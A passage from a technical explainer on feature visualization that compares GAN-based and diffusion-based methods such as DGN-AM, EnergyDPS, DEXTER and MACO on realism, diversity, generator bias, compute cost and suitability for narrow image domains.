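Diffusion models have scored higher than GANs on realism. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP-IQA, which estimates whether a picture looks more like a "good photo" than a "bad photo". They report 0.74 for the GAN method DGN-AM, and 0.89 and 0.94 for the diffusion methods DiffExplainer and DEXTER. However, DGN-AM dates from 2016, and the comparison includes no StyleGAN. The score may also favour the diffusion methods, because it is computed with CLIP and both of them use CLIP's text encoder.

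**Diversity.** This ranking is a judgement. EnergyDPS should do best for a unit with several meanings because it samples from a distribution. A search for one prompt tends to converge on a single meaning. GAN searches often return nearly identical images, though a feature-conditioned GAN can vary its images if its output depends on the noise input.

**Unusual features.** A text-to-image model is trained on a wider range of pictures than an ImageNet GAN, so it can probably generate more of what a unit might detect. But Zhou and colleagues warn that any preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns the network relies on. MACO and pixel search are therefore better for a unit that responds to something like a watermark or a compression artefact, though this too is a judgement.

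**What the generator adds.** The choice of diffusion model affects the images. When Zhou and colleagues replaced EnergyDPS's ImageNet model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. Carnemolla and colleagues tested a different kind of bias by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The share of correctly classified images barely changed (77%, compared with 75%). The search can therefore recover from a bad start, but Stable Diffusion may still influence the images.

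MACO adds the least content of its own because it uses no trained image generator, so its images are a good cross-check. If a diffusion model produces a mower on grass and MACO produces only green blades, the diffusion model may have added the mower.

### When a GAN is still the sensible choice

A GAN's clearest advantage is speed when there are many units to scan. A trained GAN needs only one pass per image, which makes large scans practical. EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image, so making four images for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate units would take about nine days on one H100 graphics processor. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per target on three H100s, or roughly two weeks for all the units. *Linking in Style* used a GAN to produce more than a million image sequences for five dog breeds. Making just one image per sequence with EnergyDPS would take about three years on one H100.

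It makes sense to scan real photographs first and then use a GAN for the units that remain unclear. Zhou and colleagues needed 4,252 seconds to search ImageNet for the images that most activate one feature, but a single run can record every unit in the layer, which reduces the time to about two seconds per unit.

A GAN also suits narrow image domains. StyleGANs work well on a single kind of image, such as faces or tissue samples, and a small GAN may model a specialist collection more easily than a general text-to-image model trained on few such images. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) claims an advantage over GANs mainly for complex scenes, such as whole buildings, but it also reports good results for faces and retinal images, so a GAN is not the only option for narrow domains. The case for using one is based more on computing needs and control than on proven quality.

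The third case is smooth edits. With a StyleGAN, a user can raise unit 2 in small steps and watch grass spread around the same mower. A prompt can't adjust a single unit this way. EnergyDPS can vary β, but the rest of the picture may change too. In one test, its images differed more from a reference picture as the activation rose. No experiment here compares the two kinds of generator on this task, so the preference for a GAN is a judgement based on how StyleGAN works.

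None of these advantages matters much for a handful of units in a classifier of everyday photographs. EnergyDPS or a similar method is then the better starting point, since it can use an existing diffusion model without new training.
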